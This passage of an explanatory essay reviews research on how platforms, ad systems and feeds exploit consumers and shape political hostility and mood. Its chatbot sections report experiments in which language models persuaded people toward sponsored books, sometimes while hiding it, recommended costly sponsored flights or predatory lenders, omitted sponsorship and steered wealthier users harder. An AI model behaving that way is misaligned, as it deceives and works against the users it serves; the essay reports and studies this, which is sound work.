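| Gloss lasts one week, A first | $61.11 | −$7.78 |
| Gloss lasts one week, B first | $66.67 | $0 |

If the gloss lasts, the platform offers A first. This earns it only 56 cents more than offering B would, but leaves the buyer $67.22 worse off. If the gloss wears off after a week, the platform earns more by offering B, because a customer who has found a good app soon pays full price for it.

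Without the data, the platform would have to guess, and half the time it would offer A first. On average, the buyer would lose $31.39 with lasting gloss and $3.89 with brief gloss. With the data, her loss doubles in the first case and disappears in the second. Without the data, she would lose money on this pair only because one of the two apps is sure to be bad. Across all the pairs she might encounter, she would break even, because she pays what the apps are worth on average.

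Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the same contrast holds in general between gloss that wears off fast enough and gloss that wears off slowly enough. The platform gains from its data in both cases.

More products can make matters worse, although in standard economic theory extra choice does not hurt a consumer. Each app in the example has a one in four chance of being glossy, so a platform has at least one glossy app 44% of the time with two apps and 94% of the time with ten. If gloss lasts and the buyer's first impressions of the apps are similar, the platform offers a glossy one first whenever it can. The proof also requires that the platform has enough products to begin with.

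All this depends on the buyer not realising how much the platform knows. A fully rational buyer could treat any offer other than the product she already rated highest as a sign of manipulation, and the platform would then gain nothing from its data. Acemoglu and colleagues think most people do not understand what platforms can infer, which is plausible, but they do not test it. They also assume that the platform's data reveals a product's gloss but not its quality, whereas a real platform can learn from returns and complaints which products are good.

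They suggest limiting the data that companies may collect, telling users how companies use it, and helping new platforms enter the market if they can credibly commit to different practices.

### Prices and sellers in targeted adverts

Schnadower Mustri and colleagues compared products in targeted adverts with products people could have found by searching. Their 487 participants visited websites drawn at random from a list of 129, and each collected links to three products from the adverts they saw. The researchers then found competing products in unpaid search results and picked other products at random. Some days later, each participant answered questions about products of all three kinds.

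The same product tended to cost more through the advert than through the search results, and adverts were more likely to lead to lower-quality vendors. People were keener to buy the advertised products than the random ones because they were more relevant, but so were the products found by search. The advertised products were still not very relevant to the people who saw them. A later version of the research, with two studies, also found little benefit to consumers, according to *Is behavioral advertising good for consumers* (2023), a summary by the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next.

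The way platforms sell adverts may help explain the higher prices. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, which costs each of them $30. One charges $40 and the other $50. If one in twenty people who click on either advert buys the kettle, the cheaper shop can afford to pay up to 50 cents a click and the more expensive shop up to $1, so the more expensive shop can outbid the cheaper one. It would lose this advantage if its higher price put off more than half of its buyers, but people who see one advert at a time may not notice that the kettle is cheaper elsewhere.

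The kettle example requires only that the buyer be reluctant to compare prices, and the study does not show that sellers exploited any other personal weakness. It also cannot separate the effect of targeting from the effect of advertising, because it compares adverts with search results. An untargeted advert might have led the buyer to the same expensive shop.

Adverts can also benefit buyers. They save people the effort of searching, and in the study they introduced people to smaller and less familiar vendors. Schnadower Mustri and colleagues cite earlier research in which people spent less after installing software that blocks adverts, and their spending fell most on brands that were new to them. They may have missed products they would have liked, or avoided ones they would have regretted buying.

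### Paid places and favoured products

Search results contain adverts too, and a search shows the seller what someone wants at that moment. In *Search Advertising*, de Cornière (2015) shows mathematically that matching adverts to searches can save people time, help them find better products and make sellers compete harder on price. But a search engine without rivals charges advertisers too much, which can cancel these benefits. It also has an incentive to let the quality of its sponsored links fall below what would be best.

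A platform may also favour its own services. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for displaying its own price-comparison service prominently in search results while demoting rivals, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The Commission cited evidence that moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half. The case concerned harm to competition, and the Commission did not measure what individual shoppers lost. The ranking that raised revenue most on the booking platform in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* was worth less to consumers than the one designed for them.

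Placing a product near the top of search results does not always make people more likely to choose it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an eBook from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". When a search page placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, not distinguishable from the 20% expected by chance.

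### Chatbots that sell

The same experiments tested a chatbot as the shop assistant. Across two studies, 2,012 regular readers of eBooks either used the search page or talked to one of five leading language models. The researchers then asked them whether the system had seemed to favour any books, and if so which. Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no favouritism.

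| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The persuading chatbot redirected to sponsored books about half of the people who would have chosen an unsponsored book on the search page. The sponsored books' position in the chat made little difference, so most of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote about them. The five models did not differ significantly.

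The warning and labels lowered the share only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a problem for the proposal to protect buyers by telling them more. People may know that a book is sponsored and still find the case for it convincing, especially if they have no reason to think the book is bad.

In this experiment, the researchers chose the sponsored books at random. People could swap their book for $1, and people the chatbot had tried to persuade kept theirs about as often as the others did, roughly a third of the time. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and by 1.2 in the search group. A few people evidently felt misled, but most who had kept their book still wanted it. The experiment measures how far a chatbot can redirect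 choices, and a seller could use that power to promote worse or more expensive products.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested whether language models would put a sponsor's interests ahead of the user's. They gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant, with instructions that suggested favouring certain airlines but did not require it. Each model chose between a cheaper flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

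Models rarely misstated the facts of a flight, but they often left out that it was sponsored. In tests of disclosure, GPT-5.1 omitted the sponsorship 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%. Wu and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission considers a ranking deceptive if it looks objective but hides that sellers paid for their places. The tests used simulated customers and models that companies have been replacing quickly, so the rates are weak evidence about any assistant on sale today.

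Users can easily defend themselves if they know they need to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test on twelve models and tested requests that an ordinary user could add. The best request cut sponsored recommendations 47-fold on average in ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. Asking for a table may help because it puts the prices side by side. But in the book experiment, fewer than one in four people noticed the promotion, so the rest would have seen no reason to ask.

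Advertising in chatbots is now a large business. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported over 100,000 advertisers in October 2026, eight months after the launch. Osmundson's (2026) *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* describes how ChatGPT's ad system infers what a person wants from several turns of conversation and then runs an auction for the advert. These adverts are sponsored placements, so the closest comparison in the book experiment is the chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and that chatbot had little effect.

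Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI began testing in September 2026, are closer to the persuading chatbot. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes them as conversations with a business's agent that start when someone clicks on an advert. People who click know that a business is behind the agent, but so did the people who saw warnings and labels, and more than half of them still chose a sponsored book.

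### Customers in difficulty

The flight-booking models also tailored their advice to each customer. Wu and colleagues put details in the requests that suggested whether the customer was well off, such as her job. On average, models recommended the expensive sponsored flight to 64.1% of privileged users and 48.6% of disadvantaged ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 74% and 27%. This spares poorer people some of the cost, but it shows that a model can infer, without being instructed to, who will object least to a high price.

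Poorer people are the likely customers for some harmful products. In another test, one sponsor was a service likely to harm the user, such as a predatory lender, and relevant to the user's request. GPT-5.1 recommended the service 71% of the time. The woman with the broken washing machine could get such a recommendation when she asks for help with money.

Gambling companies hold even more direct evidence of weakness, because people who can't control their gambling can ask a company to bar them. In 2022 Britain's Gambling Commission fined the operator of Sky Vegas, an online casino, £1.17 million for sending an offer of free spins to more than 40,000 customers who had barred themselves. The case shows that such promotions reach vulnerable people, but not that the company picked them out for their weakness, since it needed only a mailing list to send the offer. To show targeting, a regulator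 would need to compare the offers people received before they barred themselves with those sent to similar customers who gambled less compulsively.

### Agents that can buy

A shopper who gets a bad recommendation from a chatbot can still change her mind before she pays. Personal agents leave her less time to do so. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can act without being asked each time, and since November 2026 they have also been able to pay for things. In *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, Constantin (2026) explains that the user reviews the items, total and card before each purchase, then approves it with a check such as a fingerprint scan.

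This check protects her from purchases she does not want, but it protects her less from a poor choice of product. If the agent proposes a $300 machine and leaves out a similar one for $200, the approval screen will be accurate, and she may well approve the purchase. OpenAI expects people to eventually leave purchases entirely to agents, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. With a spending limit of $400, the agent could buy either machine.

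Whether an agent has a reason to choose the more expensive machine depends on who pays its maker. OpenAI currently takes no cut of purchases. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when its agent, Muse, helps them make a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). At a hypothetical fee of 5%, Meta would earn $15 from the $300 machine and $10 from the $200 one. Meta promised at launch to keep Muse conversations away from advertising (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*), but a fee on sales creates a similar conflict of interest even without adverts. There is no evidence so far that Muse favours more expensive products or businesses that pay more.

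Sataua (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. Yet more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse in its first six weeks. They use it for shopping more than for anything else, and their average purchase is over $200. Early users are probably more trusting than most people, so the two findings need not conflict.

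Researchers have not yet published a large experiment in which agents spend real people's money. The closest evidence is another test by Wu and colleagues, in which the user asked an assistant to buy from a particular company that was not a sponsor. Every model at least sometimes suggested a sponsored alternative instead, and Grok 4.1 always did.

An agent could also protect its user from exploitation. It can compare fifty shops at any hour, and it need not give in to pressure from a countdown clock. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and starts a refund request once she approves. Acemoglu and colleagues list the use of AI to correct buyers' biases among their open questions. How well agents can protect buyers will depend partly on whether sellers let them in,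 since Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform and United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets.

### When competition and repeat custom protect buyers

Economists usually answer worries about exploitation by arguing that a seller who cheats customers loses them. The experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair supports this argument, since its personalised rankings gave some weight to profit and still left customers better off. The argument is strongest where people buy often, discover a bad purchase quickly and can easily switch sellers.

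How strongly the desire for repeat custom deters a shop from steering customers depends on how likely they are to notice. Suppose steering a customer to a more expensive kettle earns the shop an extra $5, but if she notices, she leaves and the shop loses $30 in future profit. Steering then pays only if the chance that she notices is below one in six. In the book experiment, 22.3% of people noticed some bias when the chatbot was instructed to persuade, and 14.6% when it was also instructed to hide the persuasion. At the first rate, the shop would lose an average of $6.69 in future profit by steering her, more than the $5 it gains. At the second, it would lose $4.38, so steering would pay. Concern for repeat custom can therefore lead a shop to hide its steering better instead of giving it up.

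Returns and reviews help by shortening the time that a glossy product seems better than it is. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a summary of the work by Acemoglu and colleagues, treats buyers who soon correct their mistakes as equivalent to gloss that soon wears off. Someone whose jacket falls apart in a week can return it and warn the next buyer in a review. Returns and reviews don't help much with an insurance policy whose gaps appear only when someone makes a claim years later, or with a kettle that works perfectly but cost $10 too much.

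Competition between platforms benefits consumers less dependably than competition between shops. In de Cornière's model, platform competition can make people better or worse off, depending on how many advertisers use several search engines at once. Restricting targeted adverts may also have drawbacks. According to Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti in *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads*, the advertising industry argues that restrictions would hurt consumers as well as companies by undermining free online services.

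Repeat business protects customers least when their weakness is what brings them back. Someone who gambles compulsively may return every night, and a casino that judged its offers by how often people returned would count that person among its most satisfied customers.

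## What engagement-driven feeds do to hostility and political opinion

Political arguments can also bring people back every night, and a feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement may then show them more to argue about. Critics fear that this will make people dislike their political opponents more, or change people's political opinions. The gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other is called affective polarisation. Researchers often measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who rates her own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 points.

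The experiments seem to contradict each other, largely because they changed different things. Large studies of Facebook found no effect on political attitudes. A study of X found that its algorithm shifted opinions but not polarisation, and two others reduced polarisation by changing which posts people saw.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta worked with academics on a series of experiments with consenting Facebook and Instagram users. Meta could not block publication, and the academics took no payment. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, considered the studies rigorous and transparent but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

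In the best-known experiment, Guess and colleagues gave a random group of users a chronological feed for three months. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part (Princeton SPIA, 2023). People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the two platforms and more on TikTok and YouTube.

On Facebook, the chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half but increased content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that people with this feed also saw more political content, and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet they did not differ detectably from people with the algorithmic feed in affective polarisation, opinions on issues, knowledge of the election or turnout.

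In another of the project's experiments, removing reshared posts reduced the political news people saw but did not detectably change polarisation. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, also from the project, reports that removing political adverts for six weeks for random subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users had no detectable effect on polarisation, turnout or views of the candidates.

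In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the popular idea that people become hostile because they hear only from their own side. For three months, Facebook moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of half of 23,377 people. On a typical day, people with the usual feed saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while people with the altered feed saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Most of the replacements came from politically neutral sources, not from the other side. When people with the altered feed saw like-minded posts, they were more likely than before to react to, comment on or share them.

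None of the eight main attitude measures changed detectably, and seven of the estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. Nyhan and colleagues point out that political posts made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, and that people also get political information from television and friends. Even a large change to a Facebook feed may therefore have little effect on the political information a person receives overall.

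### What the null results leave open

These experiments were large enough to detect small effects, but a harmful trend can be too slow for them to detect. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, put the average rise in American affective polarisation over the past four decades at 0.6 points a year, or 0.15 points every three months. Nyhan and colleagues could detect an effect of 0.019 standard deviations. Assuming the standard deviation of the thermometer gap is 30 points, that is 0.57 points, or almost a year's rise.

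Even if like-minded posts on Facebook had caused the whole rise in polarisation, removing a third of them for three months would probably have had too small an effect to detect. This doesn't make that explanation likely, since the rise began long before Facebook existed. But the experiments are much better evidence that changing the feed would not quickly reduce polarisation than that years of using Facebook did not contribute to it.

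The comparison feed was also unusual. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, some of them to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Using a separate set of Facebook data, they estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during this period.

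The changes matter because Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. At that rate, for every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the ranked feed would contain 59. If emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's number by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them, which is 22% fewer than in the chronological feed instead of 41%. This estimate is rough because the drop began partway through the experiment and the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently.

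Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Meta had announced these changes publicly but that the researchers on the project had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News. Meta said it had been open about the changes.

The criticism applies most directly to the finding about what people saw. It applies less directly to the finding about attitudes, but that also depends on a comparison with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking. Bagchi and colleagues draw the partly hopeful conclusion that a ranking algorithm can reduce misinformation if the company wants it to.

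The experiments also included only people who had already used Facebook or Instagram, many of them for years. These people may have found some of the accounts they follow through the ranked feed, and switching the ranking off would not remove those accounts.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this possibility by studying people who had not been using the ranked feed. X users can choose between an algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. About 24% of participants were already using the chronological feed in summer 2023.

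The researchers, who worked independently of X, randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They measured the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who had used the chronological feed before the study, and the effect of switching it off among the other 3,759.

The effects below are in standard deviations. For the political measures other than polarisation, a positive number means a shift in a conservative direction.

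| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of X and engagement with it | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| All attitudes to policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
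| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An effect of 0.12 would move the average person to about the 55th percentile of the comparison group. Of those who stayed on the chronological feed, 33% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 41% of those who switched to the ranked one. The plausible range for the true effect on the overall index is wide, from 0.04 to 0.21, because relatively few people had started on the chronological feed.

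Switching the algorithm off did not simply reverse the effect of switching it on. A full reversal would have lowered the overall index by about 0.12, and the second experiment was large enough to rule out a fall of that size. This fits the null results at Meta, where researchers also took people off a ranked feed.

The algorithm did not measurably make people more attached to a party or more hostile to the other one. The estimates for this index exclude effects larger than about 0.04 in either direction. Wellbeing didn't change detectably either. People can evidently change their minds about a war or a criminal investigation without changing how they feel about the two parties, perhaps because loyalty to a party is older and firmer than an opinion about recent news.

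### Accounts that stay in the feed

To see what the algorithm promotes, Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from each person's chronological and ranked feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while the share of liberal posts differed less, at 32.0% and 33.0%. Posts by political activists made up 21.5% of the chronological feed and 27.3% of the ranked one. The largest of these differences was in posts from news organisations, which made up 26.7% of the chronological feed but 11.3% of the ranked one.

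The researchers then looked at whom people followed. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The increase was clearest for the accounts of conservative activists. There was no such change for liberal accounts, or among people who switched the algorithm off.

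Someone who discovers and follows a conservative activist through the ranked feed will still see his posts after switching back to the chronological feed. The researchers checked for this effect by examining people's chronological feeds after the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for those who had not.

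This would explain the asymmetry, because most people who switched the algorithm off had already used it and kept following the accounts they had found through it. It would also help explain why leaving a platform can have political effects when changing the feed does not, because people who leave also stop seeing those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. In a similar experiment in 2020, deactivation lowered self-reported support for Trump, but the effect was not significant at the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

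The evidence for the explanation is incomplete. No group in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the study did not directly test whether opinions last after a person returns to the chronological feed. The researchers also did not randomly assign which new accounts people kept. The drop in posts from news organisations might have changed opinions as much as the activists did.

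The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been unusual. They were slightly older, more often white and more often college-educated than the others, and they used X more for news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as wanting to control one's feed.

The conservative direction of the effect is probably specific to X at that time. Republicans and independents seem to have changed their opinions while Democrats hardly did, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, so his ownership may not explain the conservative direction. A platform that promoted activists on both sides might not shift average opinion, even if it moved many people in opposite directions.

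### Three feeds built for Bluesky

Researchers who study X or Facebook have to work with the company's own ranking, which the company can change during the experiment. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build feeds for its users. For *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady and colleagues, 2026), the researchers wrote the algorithms themselves, so they knew exactly what they were comparing.

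Researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third reduced the influence of people who post very often and showed fewer toxic posts and more constructive ones.

Moral outrage and political content were about 37% more common in the engagement-based feed than in the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more common after it, according to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. These increases are relative, so if 10 in every 100 posts in the chronological feed expressed outrage, the engagement-based feed would have had about 14 before the election and 18 after it.

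The feed also changed what people believed about others. Those with the engagement-based feed thought there was more hostility between the parties, particularly after the election. They also underestimated how inappropriate other users considered toxic posts. This isn't evidence that their own feelings changed, since people can believe that Democrats and Republicans hate each other without hating anyone themselves. But these beliefs could matter later if people become more willing to be rude because they think everyone else accepts it.

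Over the eight weeks, participants posted, liked and shared in much the same way whichever feed they had. The study may have hidden some differences by requiring everyone to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. Bluesky users also lean left, and their default feed is chronological.

The researchers built a plain engagement-based ranking themselves, so the study is good evidence that predicting engagement is enough to amplify outrage, whatever a platform's owner wants. The 2023 audit of Twitter found that a commercial feed also tended to amplify outrage.

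### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between feeds changes many things at once, including how many posts come from news organisations, activists and friends. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) changed only the position or number of hostile political posts in X's ranked feed.

A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between parties and distrust of other people. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of the eight. The participants were 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024, whose feeds all had at least 5% political content.

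After three days without changes, the extension altered the feeds for a week. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer of them. In the other, it added hostile posts that agreed with the person's politics, so people saw 23% more. Each experiment had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
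| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Warmth towards the other party, while using the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger while using the feed, from 0 to 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed, from 0 to 100 | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The changes in warmth equal about three years of the long-term American trend. They are also uncertain. For the group that saw fewer hostile posts, the data are consistent with a change of anywhere from 0.15 to 4.1 degrees. But two separate experiments moved people in opposite directions, which makes a chance result less likely. Nearly three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed any effect of the extension, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

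The emotional effects were brief. In the final survey, the groups no longer differed significantly in how often they remembered feeling angry or sad. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth only up to the day after the experiment, so the effect on warmth may have faded soon afterwards too.

### Why one week on X did what three months on Facebook did not

An obvious explanation is that the X experiment removed more hostile posts. The table combines figures from the studies to estimate how many hostile posts a person saw each day.

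| Change to the feed | Hostile posts a day with the usual feed | With the altered feed | Effect on feelings towards the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, fewer like-minded sources | 8.4 | 7.2 | None detected |
| Facebook, chronological | about 8 | 4 to 5 | None detected |
| X, hostile posts moved down | about 17 | 1 to 2 | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |

The Facebook studies counted uncivil language, while the X study counted hostility towards political opponents and democratic rules. A calm post that calls the other party's voters traitors may divide people more than an uncivil one that swears about the weather.

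A weakness of this explanation is that Facebook should have shown the larger change if the effects of such posts added up over time. A person would have seen about 360 fewer uncivil posts over three months on Facebook's chronological feed, compared with about 110 fewer hostile posts in a week on the altered X feed. The results make more sense if people's feelings depend mostly on what they have seen in the past few days, or if hostility does more harm than bad language.

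The same reasoning may explain why Gauthier and colleagues found no change in polarisation on X. Based on the Twitter audit's figures, switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one would cut hostile political posts by about a sixth, compared with 91% in the reranking experiment. If the effect on feelings is proportional to the cut, warmth towards the other party would rise by about 0.4 degrees, which would be very hard to detect. Hostile posts can therefore affect people's feelings even though switching off X's algorithm has no measurable effect on polarisation.

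The reranking experiment also shows that a feed can become less hostile without an obvious drop in engagement, at least for a week. Neither group differed significantly from its control group in time spent, likes, reposts or replies. People engaged more with political posts than with others, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. A ranking that promotes political posts because people engage with them may therefore promote hostile posts along with moderate ones.

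### Six months on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether such effects last. Stray and colleagues held a competition for alternative algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people randomly assigned to one of the five algorithms. A control group kept the usual feeds. The final sample was 9,386 people.

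Two of the algorithms ranked constructive posts higher, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. Another replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The others added either posts that went against political stereotypes or news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political leanings.

Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap on the feeling thermometer narrowed by about 1.5 points, as much as it grows in two and a half years on the long-term trend. People felt warmer towards the other party but also cooler towards their own, so greater goodwill explains only part of the change.

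The reduction in polarisation was clearest for the algorithm that ranked insults and outrage lower (−0.042) and the one that added news (−0.044). The estimates for the other three also suggested less polarisation but were not statistically significant, and the study was too small to show which algorithm was best. In the survey, people also became slightly more trusting of others in general. The study detected no change in their wellbeing, empathy with the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, even though one group had received extra news for months.

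The researchers tested ten main outcomes. If the algorithms had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold. Three passed, which is more than chance would usually produce, and the researchers had chosen the outcomes and the pooled analysis in advance. The finding on polarisation is credible, but the effect is so small that the study needs to be repeated.

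Time on the platforms changed by less than half a minute a day. It fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The researchers do not know why X differed. The increase suggests that X's ranking was not maximizing the time people spent there, so making a feed less divisive may not always reduce use of a platform.

Users liked the new feeds slightly less. An index of their reported experiences fell by 0.038 standard deviations. Users who received extra news were among those whose polarisation fell most, but their index fell by 0.068. The project's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that news about the other side may be depressing, or that the algorithms needed more testing with users. The algorithm that moved insults down reduced polarisation about as much, without significantly worsening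 users' reported experiences.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, whereas most people use social media mainly on their phones. If someone spends a fifth of her social media time at a computer, the extension changes only about a fifth of what she sees. Changing all of it would reduce her polarisation by about 0.135 standard deviations instead of 0.027, if the effect grows in proportion to the share changed. That is a generous assumption, because each additional change may have less effect. The participants also all used these sites on a desktop and agreed to install an extension, so they may not respond as other users would.

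### Filter bubbles on YouTube

YouTube has been at the centre of fears about filter bubbles, in which a recommender shows people more and more of what they already agree with. Stray and colleagues cite *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu and others, 2025), a set of experiments in which brief exposure to one-sided recommendations did little to polarise people. Gauthier and colleagues cite other studies that found little evidence that YouTube's algorithm creates filter bubbles.

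These results agree with those of Nyhan and colleagues, who showed Facebook users somewhat fewer posts from like-minded sources and found no change in polarisation. Which side a post comes from may matter less for polarisation than how it treats the other side. A conservative who watches ten calm videos arguing for lower taxes hears only her own side's case, but the videos give her no reason to despise anyone.

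The political side that content comes from can still make some difference. In another experiment that Stray and colleagues cite, Facebook users subscribed to news outlets from the other side, and polarisation fell by about one point on the thermometer. The YouTube experiments were also short and used simulated platforms, so they are weak evidence about people who watch the same channels for years. People in a brief session have no time to build up a list of followed accounts, which may be how X's algorithm has lasting effects.

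### Effects on people outside the experiment

Nearly all these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left the rest of the platform unchanged, so they don't capture a possible effect on what people write. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that users learn from engagement-based ranking what kinds of posts spread, which gradually changes the supply of posts for everyone.

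Imagine a politician who writes ten posts a week, five of them attacks on opponents. He notices that the attacks reach twice as many people as his other posts, and after a few months he writes eight attacks a week. He is writing for the millions who still have the ranked feed, but a follower whom researchers have given a chronological feed also sees eight attacks instead of five. The experiment compares her with a follower on the ranked feed, who is exposed to the extra attacks too. The attacks may have made both followers more hostile, but the comparison would not show this.

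Readers can also affect one another. If a less hostile feed leads someone to write fewer insults, her friends will see fewer of them even if their own ranking stays the same. The evidence for this is mixed. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that people wrote less toxic posts when an extension hid most of the toxic posts in their feeds. On Bluesky, however, people's behaviour did not change significantly with the feed. The extension removed much more toxic material than the Bluesky feeds probably did, which could explain the difference.

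Stray and colleagues expect that their algorithms would reduce polarisation more than they did in the experiment if a platform adopted one for everyone, because friends and professional authors would adapt too. This is plausible but untested. Authors might also learn to write hostile posts that the classifiers miss, which would weaken the effect.

A platform could find out by changing the feed for everyone in some regions but not others, so that most of a person's friends had the same feed as she did. Local politicians and newspapers would then have a reason to write differently. National figures often write the posts people argue about most, but they would have no such reason, because most of their readers would still have the old feed.

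## Repeated exposure, compulsive use and mental health

Sad posts, like hostile ones, can hold people's attention without pleasing them. A woman who has just lost a friend may watch a video about grief to the end because it comforts her, or because it upsets her and she can't look away. The platform records a completed view either way. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the European Commission as saying that when someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss or body image, TikTok's system treats this as "positive signs of interest" and recommends more.

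### How distress can call up more distress

Suppose one in twenty videos in the woman's feed is sad, and after each session the platform sets the next mix in proportion to how long she watched each kind. The table shows how the share of sad videos grows if she watches each one three times as long as any other video, or one and a half times as long.

| | Three times as long | One and a half times as long |
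|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 5% |
| After one session | 14% | 7% |
| After three sessions | 59% | 15% |
| After five sessions | 93% | 29% |

As in the jazz example, the feed narrows even if the videos have no effect on the viewer. It narrows faster if they also make her sadder and sadness makes her watch such videos for longer. *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health* (Kelly and Sharot, 2025) found evidence of a similar cycle in web browsing. The researchers scored the emotional tone of the web pages people read, and found that those with worse mental health read more negative pages. In an experiment, people given negative pages to read felt worse afterwards and then chose more negative pages themselves. No recommender picked the pages in this study, but a feed that learns from such choices could add to the effect.

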